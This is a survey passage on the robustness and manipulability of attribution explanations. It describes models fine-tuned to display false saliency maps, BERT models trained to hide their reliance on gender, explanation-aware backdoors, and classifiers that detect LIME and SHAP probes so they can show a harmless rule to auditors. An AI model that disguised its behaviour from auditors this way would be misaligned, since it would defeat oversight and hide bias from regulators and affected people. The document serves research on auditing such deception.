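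This is close to the original case for stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, held that similar inputs should have similar explanations, for two reasons. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and people who want to use a simple explanation in place of the model need it to work for neighbouring inputs as well. They measured instability as the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the change in the input:

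$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

On a two-feature dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network differed greatly between some neighbouring inputs. This again suggests that the model contributes to the instability. The method also matters, because methods that query the model on altered inputs tended to be less stable than gradient methods across the experiments.

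A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes a case where the method is at fault. If an explanation is much more sensitive to small input changes than the model is, its largest infidelity error in the neighbourhood of the input has a lower bound set by the gap between the two sensitivities. Some explanations in that neighbourhood must therefore be wrong about the model. Judging whether the method is at fault requires comparing how much the explanation changes with how much the model's behaviour changes, and deciding what counts as a change in that behaviour.

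### When two inputs count as similar

Most studies treat two inputs as similar if they are close together and get the same label. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes another definition, in which a stable explanation changes little when only unimportant features vary. This definition is circular in practice, because people compute attributions to find out which features are unimportant.

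A model can also compute the same label in different ways for two similar inputs. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to separate two classes of points and made slightly altered copies of some test points. All the copies kept their label, but the network's internal representation of some of them resembled that of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change in such cases, and propose dividing the explanation's relative change by the relative change in the model's internal representation or output. If the explanation changes by 50 per cent, the input by 1 per cent and the internal representation by 40 per cent, the instability is 50 relative to the input and 1.25 relative to the representation.

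Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, build this idea into the definition of similarity. They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for both. For each image, they trained a generator to produce similar images, then measured the average distance between the attributions of those images and the attribution of the original. They did this for a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three image datasets. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

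The constant ranking is weak evidence for Kiourti and colleagues' claim that their measure isolates the weaknesses of the method from those of the network, because a measure that ranked methods alphabetically would be just as constant. Their tolerance is also loose. They allowed logits to differ by up to 5, and a rise of 5 in the predicted class's logit multiplies its odds over another class by about 148 if the other class's logit stays the same. But even a strict tolerance would not rule out the manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues, which have completely different saliency maps although the network's outputs stay almost constant. An average over generated images could miss such a case, because ordinary neighbours dominate the average while an attacker looks for the worst one.

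One of their results is a reason not to judge attribution methods by stability alone. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, meaning its scores were the worst at predicting the effect of removing features. Integrated gradients were less robust but more faithful. The two properties do not always conflict, however. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness under some assumptions, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. That is plausible where the instability is noise added by the method, but where the model's output itself changes sharply with the input, smoothing removes accurate information about the model.

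### Shifts that make no difference to the reader

Some of the reported fragility comes from the way studies measure it. Suppose a saliency map highlights the edge of a petal as a line one pixel wide, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the left. The top-*k* overlap is zero, but a reader would draw the same conclusion from both maps. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, therefore count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a small window around a top pixel of the other map. On the MNIST digit images and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the overlap after Ghorbani's top-*k* attack was near 40 per cent by the usual measure and above 90 per cent with a window of 3 × 3 pixels.

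The second figure partly reflects the window size. An MNIST picture has only 784 pixels, and 3 × 3 windows around 100 evenly spaced pixels cover all of them. The top 100 pixels are usually clustered and cover less, but the result means little unless we know how much two unrelated maps would overlap by the same measure. Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for pictures of flowers, and classed 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 30 per cent with ordinary overlap. The 70 per cent includes people who saw that the maps differed but could relate both to the picture. The survey therefore shows that altered maps often remain plausible, which would not be enough to reassure a doctor.

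Their criticism is convincing for random noise and for attacks that optimise top-*k* overlap. It does not apply to the attribution map that moved from a truck to a cloud, or to the cat-shaped map for an image of a dog. It also does not apply to loan data, where features have no neighbours, so a shift in attribution from income to postcode is never a harmless local one.

### Advice that has to jump

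Some explanations ought to change abruptly in response to a small change in the input. A refused applicant may want recourse, a change they can make that would reverse the decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points toward such a change whenever one exists. They prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous, where continuous means that small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the attribution. The result holds for almost any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.

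The function *f(x)* = *x*² is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Moving right by 2 adds 4*x* + 4, which is enough whenever *x* is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works whenever *x* is at most 0.75. Every user therefore has some recourse, but those below −0.75 must move left, so their attribution has to be negative, and those above 0.75 must move right, so theirs has to be positive. If the attribution changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A user at that point gets no direction, although either would work.

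Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated check of profile pictures. The check accepts a photo if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero at every pixel. For one such rejected photo, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't show the user what to change, though darkening the background would have got the photo accepted. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's maps change continuously, so by the theorem there must be models for which it fails to provide recourse.

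Recourse and stability do not conflict for every model. If users can change any feature and the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves it, the direction to the nearest accepted input changes continuously. A linear score with a cut-off meets this condition. Fokkema and colleagues expect a conflict for most models more complicated than that, including a linear model with one squared feature. They would prioritize recourse over stability, and suggest that an explanation could list all the directions that provide recourse instead of choosing one.

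A map that an attacker can turn into any picture is still faulty. In the *x*² example, by contrast, the advice switches between two correct options, and anyone can check either one by making the change and rerunning the model.

### Which uses need stability

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) proposes balancing faithfulness and robustness according to the task. Stability matters little for debugging. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, in a different way for each image. If a developer wants to trace outputs back to inputs, the attribution map should show that noise, and a map that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs exposes a defect in the model.

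Someone who wants to learn about the world from the model needs more stable explanations. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the explanation should be at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so, because a scientist can learn about the phenomenon only from features the model uses consistently. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, similarly argues on philosophical grounds that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to capture real patterns in the world.

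A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs the highlighted region to stay in place when the scanner adds a little noise, but can ignore shifts of a pixel or two. Similarly, if rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars changes the main reason for a refusal from debt to income, the refusal letter should not give either reason alone. In both cases, the explanation should stay largely the same when the input changes in ways its user considers irrelevant. Advice on what an applicant could change to be approved only has to work, and may differ sharply between two similar applicants.

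Instability can help an auditor looking for discrimination. If gender's score is zero for one applicant and large for a nearly identical one, the zero is weak evidence that the model ignores gender. The large score deserves investigation, starting with whether a real applicant could have the second applicant's features.

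## Models trained to display a chosen saliency map

The owner of a model can retrain it once and change the saliency maps for every picture it classifies afterwards, whereas an attacker who perturbs inputs has to alter each picture separately. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income model relies on race. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the model until its explanations no longer show it. A regulator can check the retrained model's accuracy on held-out data but doesn't have the original model to compare its explanations against.

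### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the map

Heo's program starts from a trained network with weights *w*₀ and continues the training with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(w)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}(w,w_0)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting wrong labels. The map term measures how far the saliency maps are from the ones the manipulator wants, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. Saliency maps and predictions both depend on the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce both terms together.

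Heo and colleagues call a manipulation passive if it makes the maps uninformative and active if it makes them false. They tried three passive versions: one draws the map towards the frame around the picture, one lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, and one pushes the map's centre of mass away from its original position. For active fooling, they pasted photographs of African elephants and fire engines together and trained the network to swap the two maps, so that the map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine and the map for "fire engine" highlights the elephant.

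They manipulated three networks pretrained on ImageNet, using two kinds of map. One was Grad-CAM, which multiplies the activations in the last convolutional layer by their gradients to give a coarse heat map. The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), computed back to a late layer instead of to the pixels. The table shows the percentage of test pictures on which the manipulation succeeded. The passive manipulations were tested on 10,000 pictures and the swap on 200. Where two figures appear, the first is for elephant maps and the second for fire-engine maps.

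| Manipulation | Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Suppress the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Suppress the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Move the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
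| Swap two classes | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Swap two classes | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0 |

Heo and colleagues set the thresholds for success by looking at maps and judging at what loss value the manipulation seemed to have worked, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, it is clearly easier to make a map useless than to make it show a specific falsehood, and the swap failed on DenseNet121. They suggest that their threshold partly explains that failure, since some of the network's maps had visibly changed.

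Manipulating one kind of map often changed others, but not reliably. Swapping the LRP maps of VGG19 also swapped the Grad-CAM maps in 96.5 per cent of cases. Training the same network to highlight the frame in its Grad-CAM maps produced the same highlight in only 5.8 per cent of its LRP maps and none of its gradient maps. An auditor who computes a second kind of map may therefore catch the manipulation, or may be misled in the same way by both maps.

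Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first answer, fell by about 2 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy, which counts the right label anywhere in its first five, fell by about 1 point. The worst case was ResNet50 with LRP maps drawn to the frame, where top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.0 per cent. Heo and colleagues say that the losses from the swap were spread over all 1,000 classes, not concentrated on the two they had tampered with. But in their figures for VGG19, where the LRP swap worked best, accuracy on fire engines, one of those two classes, fell from 94 to 78 per cent. That is a drop of 8 pictures out of 50, so it could be partly chance, but one would expect damage in a class that had been tampered with.

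The manipulation worked on Grad-CAM even though Grad-CAM passes the random-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues. It worked even on a ResNet50 that Heo and colleagues had trained to keep its predicted labels when the input was adversarially perturbed.

### Whether the model's reasoning had changed too

The new map could be accurate if retraining changed what the network relies on. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated by suppressing the highest-scoring pixels. They deleted parts of 10,000 images, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and measured how fast the output of the original and manipulated networks fell. When they deleted parts in the order given by the original map, the manipulated network's output fell almost exactly as fast as the original's. When they used the manipulated map, both networks' outputs fell more slowly than with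 random deletions. So the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new map highlighted parts that mattered less than random ones.

This is good evidence for that network, at least on average. It does not automatically apply to Heo and colleagues' most socially relevant example, a classifier trained to predict income from the Adult data, a standard set of US census records. LRP gave high scores to race and sex. After the network was retrained with a penalty on those two scores, LRP no longer highlighted them, and accuracy was essentially the same. Heo and colleagues describe this as disguising the bias, which is probably right, but equal accuracy does not prove it. The Adult data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a network could stop using the sex column and lose very little accuracy. The low score for sex would then be correct, although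 the model would still discriminate by sex through another column.

### Slopes that real data leave undetermined

Anders and colleagues asked why the manipulation Heo reported is possible. Training determines how the output changes along the data manifold, the thin surface where real inputs lie, but not how it changes in directions that leave it. A gradient map contains the slopes in all directions, and for images most directions lead off the surface.

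Their theorem makes this precise. Let the surface have *d* dimensions and the whole input space *D*. Near any real input, choose coordinates so that *u* gives the position along the surface and *z* the distance from it in each of the remaining *D* − *d* directions. Every real input has *z* = 0. Given a model *g*, define a second model

$$\tilde g(u,z)=g(u)+\sum_{j=d+1}^{D}v_j(u)\,z_j$$

The sum is zero everywhere on the surface, so the two models give identical outputs for every real input and have the same training, validation and test error. But the slope of the second model in direction *j* is *vⱼ*, which the manipulator can choose freely. This formula only works near one point, so the rest of the proof combines many such local formulas into a single smooth function.

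If the new map and the target are both rescaled so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most *d*/*D*. This is because the *D* − *d* components off the surface match the target exactly, and each of the *d* components along it differs from the target by at most 1.

A map can satisfy this bound without resembling the target. For small pictures of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated that the surface has about 30 dimensions out of 784, which gives a bound of 0.038. If a tenth of the pixels in the target map score 0.5 and the rest score 0, a completely blank map differs from it by a mean squared error of only 0.025, which is within the bound. The theorem does establish that nearly all the slopes can be chosen freely, but experiments are needed to show whether the result looks like the target.

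Anders and colleagues retrained networks on the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a loss much like Heo's, except that it penalised departures from the original network's outputs instead of wrong labels. The target map for every picture was an image of the number 42. On test pictures held out from training, the resulting maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target. A single manipulated network displayed the number in its gradient maps, its gradients multiplied by the input, and its integrated gradients.

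They report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. That is about right for the digit and clothing datasets, where the largest drop was 0.24 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the method they attacked.

### The credit model with a redundant feature

The bank's credit model shows the same thing with arithmetic. Because every real applicant pays taxes of exactly 0.4 times income, the quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for everyone, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision:

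$$\tilde w=(0.9,\;0.1,\;0)+\lambda\,(0,\;0.4,\;-1)$$

With λ = 5 the weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 2.1 and −5. Take a man with an income of 1, who pays taxes of 0.4, and multiply each weight by his value for that feature:

| Feature | Original contribution | With λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Taxes | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Gender has dropped from first place to third, and its share of the absolute scores has fallen from 90 to 18 per cent. Anders and colleagues used synthetic applicants, because the licences of the real credit datasets did not allow them to publish the results, and they set λ to 1,000. At that setting the man's scores are 0.9, 400.1 and −400, and gender's share is about 0.1 per cent, which would be too small to see on a bar chart.

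In this example, the large cancelling scores should reveal the manipulation. An auditor who knows how taxes relate to income can add the two scores, which gives 0.1 and restores the original explanation. Even without that knowledge, it is a warning sign if the scores total 1 but their absolute values total 5, and a much stronger one if the absolute values total 801. The bank also hasn't reduced gender's score, which is still 0.9 out of a total of 1.0 and only looks small beside the inflated scores for income and taxes.

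The manipulation doesn't fully hide gender in a refusal letter either. The woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 gets attributions of −0.9 for gender, +1.05 for income and −1.0 for taxes. A letter listing the two strongest reasons against her would still include gender, second after taxes.

The warning signs are easy to lose, though. Anders and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and scaled them to add up to one, as is common for images. This hides the fact that two scores cancelled and how small their total was. An image also has no known formula linking its pixels, so an auditor wouldn't know which scores to combine. Large scores of opposite sign don't prove bad intent, because honest regressions on nearly proportional features often produce large weights of opposite sign. Whatever the cause, the separate scores for income and taxes mean little in such a model, and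 an auditor should ask for their sum.

### What the theorem needs, and what it does not

The credit example depends on an exact relation between the features. Suppose instead that real tax payments vary between 38 and 42 per cent of income. For an applicant with an income of 1, the added term can then be as large as 0.02λ instead of zero. This shifts the score by up to 0.1 when λ = 5, enough to change some decisions near the cut-off, and by up to 20 when λ = 1,000, which makes the model useless. A manipulator therefore has less freedom when the relations in the data are looser. A loan model with a dozen weakly related features offers much less freedom than an image model, at least for this kind of manipulation.

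A large *d*/*D* does not make tabular data safe. In the credit example, the surface has two dimensions out of three, so the theorem's bound is 0.67 and guarantees almost nothing, but one redundant feature was still enough to rank gender last. When a feature has only two values, the data also don't constrain the slope between them. No real applicant lies between −1 and 1 on gender, so an auditor learns more by comparing the model's outputs at those two values than by computing a gradient.

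For some maps the manipulator doesn't need a thin data surface at all. Most image classifiers compute a logit *z* for each class and turn these raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same amount *t* to every logit changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+t}}=\frac{e^{t}e^{z_c}}{e^{t}\sum_i e^{z_i}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The amount *t* can depend on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this lets someone change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without changing any probability, for both real and artificial inputs. Software conventionally computes gradient maps from the logits.

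Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19 without retraining it. They added the same term to every logit, and that term depends only on the top-left corner of the image. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted that corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a handful of images, but the result for the probabilities is guaranteed because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

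One remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit. But when a network is very confident, its probabilities barely respond to changes in the logits. At a probability of 0.999, for example, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is only about 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random noise from training can then dominate the map. An auditor could instead explain the difference between two classes' logits, where *t* also cancels and the slope does not flatten in this way. A credit model with a single score does not have this loophole, because its probability of approval determines its logit.

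Srinivas and Fleuret also try to explain why gradient maps from models that have not been manipulated usually highlight sensible parts of a picture, even though the data do not fix the gradients of the logits. They suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, to strengthen or weaken that implicit model. Strengthening it gave maps that were better at picking out irrelevant pixels, and weakening it gave worse ones. If they are right, a sensible-looking map may partly show what a typical dog looks like rather than what made the network choose "dog" over "cat".

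The theorem also guarantees that some function agrees exactly on real data, but the retrained networks agreed only approximately. It does not show that a network of a given size can represent such a function or that training will find it, which may explain Heo's failure to swap the maps of DenseNet121. Similar accuracy is also a much weaker condition than equal predictions. Two ResNet50 networks with accuracies of 76.1 and 73.0 per cent must disagree on at least 3.1 per cent of pictures, and could disagree on as many as 51 per cent if they never made a mistake on the same picture. Anders and colleagues compared the outputs directly and found mean squared differences in the probabilities of the order of 0.001.

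### Why averaging slopes helps against some manipulations

A gradient at a single point is the easiest kind of attribution to manipulate. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a small, rapidly oscillating wave to a model's loss, and the same method works on its output. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000*x*) to the output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1. Methods that average slopes over a distance are almost unaffected by such waves. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, this one changes the average slope by at most 0.001.

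This fits one of the results from Heo and colleagues, who tried to fool SmoothGrad, a method that averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input. VGG19 lost around 10 per cent of its top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked properly fooled.

Averaging does not help when the added slope is constant. In the credit example, the extra weights on income and taxes are the same everywhere, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero still gives 0.9, 2.1 and −2.0. SHAP gives the same values if it treats the features as independent and the reference averages are zero. Both methods depend on the model's behaviour off the data manifold. Anders and colleagues therefore propose discarding the part of the map that points off the manifold.

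### Text models

Language models can be manipulated in the same way. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found that Heo's approach of retraining the whole network noticeably reduced accuracy on text. They instead combined a BERT classifier with a smaller network that has very large gradients on words of their choice. The smaller network's outputs are nearly the same for every class, so it barely affects the prediction. The combined model gave the same prediction as the original for 99 per cent of film reviews and 98 per cent of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference.

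The next table shows how often the first word of the text got the highest score, before and after Wang and colleagues directed the gradients to it.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Logical inference | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |

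The researchers could also direct the gradients to stop words such as "a" and "of", but in question answering this reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps were also easy to control on an LSTM, an older type of text network.

SmoothGrad, which resisted manipulation on VGG19, gave no protection here. The noise may have been too slight to average out the added gradients, but the two experiments also differ in model, data and method. Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method giving equal attributions to any two models with equal outputs on all inputs, and their two models were nearly equal. But when they also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8 per cent of film reviews, though in only 5.6 per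 cent of the inference examples. Anders and colleagues also controlled integrated gradients on images, where the models only had to agree on real pictures.

In a test closer to an audit, Wang and colleagues built a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed 90% of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage a gender bias. After the manipulation, the average gradient score of pronouns such as "he" and "her" fell from 0.017 to 0.006, below the average for all words. Integrated gradients still showed the bias, scoring the pronouns 0.021 before the manipulation and 0.023 after.

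Attention weights can also be manipulated. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that text models can learn to give almost no attention to gender words while still relying on them. Their evidence of continued reliance is stronger than Heo's for the income model. In one task, the label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography. The best model reached 72.8 per cent accuracy without the pronouns, but a manipulated BERT reached 99.9 per cent while giving them practically no attention, so it must have used them.

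Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the manipulation would mislead people. Three graduate students looked at predictions of a similar surgeon-or-physician model with the attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when the highlighting showed the original weights, and none when it showed the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but they agreed almost completely.

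These text models are classifiers and question-answering systems from around 2020. Work on newer types of model has begun. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that targeted manipulation can change the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, without changing its predictions. Baniecki and Biecek also describe explanation-aware backdoors, which make a network display a false explanation only for inputs that contain a particular pattern. They found no defence that clearly addressed these backdoors.

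Wang and colleagues recommend that auditors use several analysis methods, as different as possible. They expect misleading gradients to have no effect on LIME and SHAP, which use only a model's outputs. This is true when the gradients come from a ripple too small to affect the outputs, but not when they come from steady slopes like those in the credit example. They leave open whether a single model could mislead every method at once.

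## Models that answer LIME and SHAP differently from real cases

LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so an owner who wants to hide something from them has to change the outputs themselves. Slack and colleagues showed that this is possible with little or no change to decisions about real people, because both methods learn about a model mainly from artificial inputs. Their models combine a biased rule *f*, a harmless rule ψ and a detector that judges whether an input looks like a real case:

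$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model applies the biased rule to real people and the harmless rule to most of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The attribution therefore mostly describes a rule that the model applies to few or no real cases.

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares such models to the diesel cars at the center of an emissions scandal, whose software detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. In both cases, software can detect the test because its conditions differ from ordinary use. The model's owner doesn't need to know when an audit is taking place, because the detector examines each input separately.

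### A disguise for the bank's model

Suppose the bank approves all men and refuses all women when taxes are 0.4 times income, as they are for every real applicant. For any other input, it ignores gender and approves if income is at least 0.75.

For tables of numbers, LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so hardly any of its altered copies keep the relation between income and taxes. The model therefore applies the income rule to almost all of them, and LIME reports that income decided the case.

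SHAP is harder to mislead. Take the refused woman, with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, and a single reference applicant, a man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4. SHAP compares the outputs for all eight mixtures of the two, where 1 means approval:

| Taken from the woman | Gender, income, taxes | Looks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | man, 1, 0.4 | real | 1 |
| Gender | woman, 1, 0.4 | real | 0 |
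| Income | man, 0.5, 0.4 | artificial | 0 |
| Taxes | man, 1, 0.2 | artificial | 1 |
| Gender and income | woman, 0.5, 0.4 | artificial | 0 |
| Gender and taxes | woman, 1, 0.2 | artificial | 1 |
| Income and taxes | man, 0.5, 0.2 | real | 1 |
| Everything | woman, 0.5, 0.2 | real | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives −0.67 to gender, −0.67 to income and +0.33 to taxes. Without the disguise, gender would get −1 and the other two features 0. Income now ties with gender. Gender still gets weight partly because half of the mixtures look real, so the biased rule decides them.

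The other reason is SHAP's additivity rule, which here makes the scores add up to −1, the woman's output minus the man's. Both are real applicants, so the biased rule alone determines that total. If the man had an income of 0.6 and taxes of 0.24, the income rule would refuse both applicants, so it could not account for the difference in their outputs. The scores would then be −0.67 for gender and −0.17 each for income and taxes, with gender clearly first. How well the disguise works against SHAP therefore varies from case to case.

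LIME has no additivity rule, so its fitted line does not have to reproduce the model's output for the applicant, who is at most one point among thousands in the regression.

### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets. COMPAS, named after the risk score it contains, holds the Florida defendants' records. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only race for COMPAS, only the share of white residents for Communities and Crime, and only sex for German Credit.

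The harmless rule used one or two decoy features. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, these were random numbers unrelated to race. When there were two, the rule output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Slack and colleagues built the models on 90 per cent of each dataset and explained the models' predictions for the rest.

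Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the experiments and added IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without a regression. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the protected feature did not get the highest score.

| Dataset and decoys | LIME, original | LIME, rerun | SHAP, original | SHAP, rerun | IME, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 100 | 100 | 84 | 57 | 23 |
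| COMPAS, two | nearly all | 90 | 67 | 67 | 6 |
| Communities and Crime, one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 93 |
| Communities and Crime, two | nearly all | 100 | 71 | 79 | 44 |
| German Credit, one | 91 | 100 | 85 | 90 | 33 |

LIME almost always failed. For one COMPAS defendant, its coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP failed in most cases, but in the original experiments it did better against two decoys than against one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to additivity, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single feature stands out. Race is then more likely to rank first.

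Two other reruns support the main result. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, got nearly identical results on COMPAS, though they used much of the original code. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, found that with two decoys on COMPAS, race was never the top-ranked feature under LIME but was in 41.6 per cent of cases under SHAP. LIME's failure is therefore well established, but how often SHAP fails depends a good deal on the experiment's details.

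A protected feature that loses first place can still appear lower in the ranking. Slack and colleagues report that under LIME, with one decoy, the protected feature ranked second or third about as often as other features did. But when Biradar and colleagues repeated the LIME experiment on German Credit, gender ranked second in every case, so an auditor who read past the top score would have found it.

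### What the disguise cost

The models built to mislead LIME made the same decision as the biased rule in all the real test cases. Those built to mislead SHAP matched it in only 91 per cent of cases on COMPAS, 80 per cent on German Credit and 75 per cent on Communities and Crime. SHAP's artificial inputs look more like real ones than LIME's do, so the detector misclassified some real cases as artificial and passed them to the harmless rule.

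A random harmless rule agrees with the biased rule about half the time, so 75 per cent agreement means that the model mistakenly used the harmless rule for roughly half of the communities. On COMPAS, 91 per cent agreement implies that it did so for about 18 per cent of defendants. This estimate fits a direct count by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, who found that their models used the harmless rule for 18 to 20 per cent of defendants.

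In those cases the decoy determined the output, so an explanation that ranks it first is correct. The SHAP figure of 100 per cent for Communities and Crime therefore overstates the deception, since about half of those explanations may have been correct. Agreement varies between implementations, though. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the models and measured 97 to 99 per cent agreement on Communities and Crime, 91 to 93 per cent on COMPAS and 83 per cent on German Credit.

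The bias also remains visible in the model's decisions. The biased rule for COMPAS labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so a simple comparison of outcomes by race would reveal the bias. Such extreme rules make it easy to tell whether an explanation is wrong, but the experiments do not show how well the method would hide a moderate bias mixed with legitimate reasons.

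### How easily a detector can spot the artificial inputs

Slack and colleagues varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS and measured it by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are artificial, and recall, the share of artificial inputs that the detector flags. LIME usually ranked race first when the detector was poor, but became very easy to mislead once the F1 score passed about 0.8. SHAP's rankings began to change at about 0.45, but the effect grew gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Chauhan and colleagues put the turning points at about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for SHAP.

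An F1 score of 0.8 is easier to reach than it sounds. If half of all inputs are artificial, a detector that flags every input has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which already gives an F1 score of 0.67.

LIME's sudden change probably comes from its regression, which gives race and the decoy weight roughly in proportion to how many altered copies each rule classifies. For most defendants, the decoy overtakes race at about the same point, when the harmless rule classifies more than half of the copies.

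Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well detectors tell real inputs from artificial ones. They averaged each detector's success rates on the two kinds of input, so guessing would score 0.5. Against LIME, the detectors scored 0.99 on all three datasets. Against SHAP, they scored 0.71 on German Credit, 0.82 on COMPAS and 0.85 on Communities and Crime.

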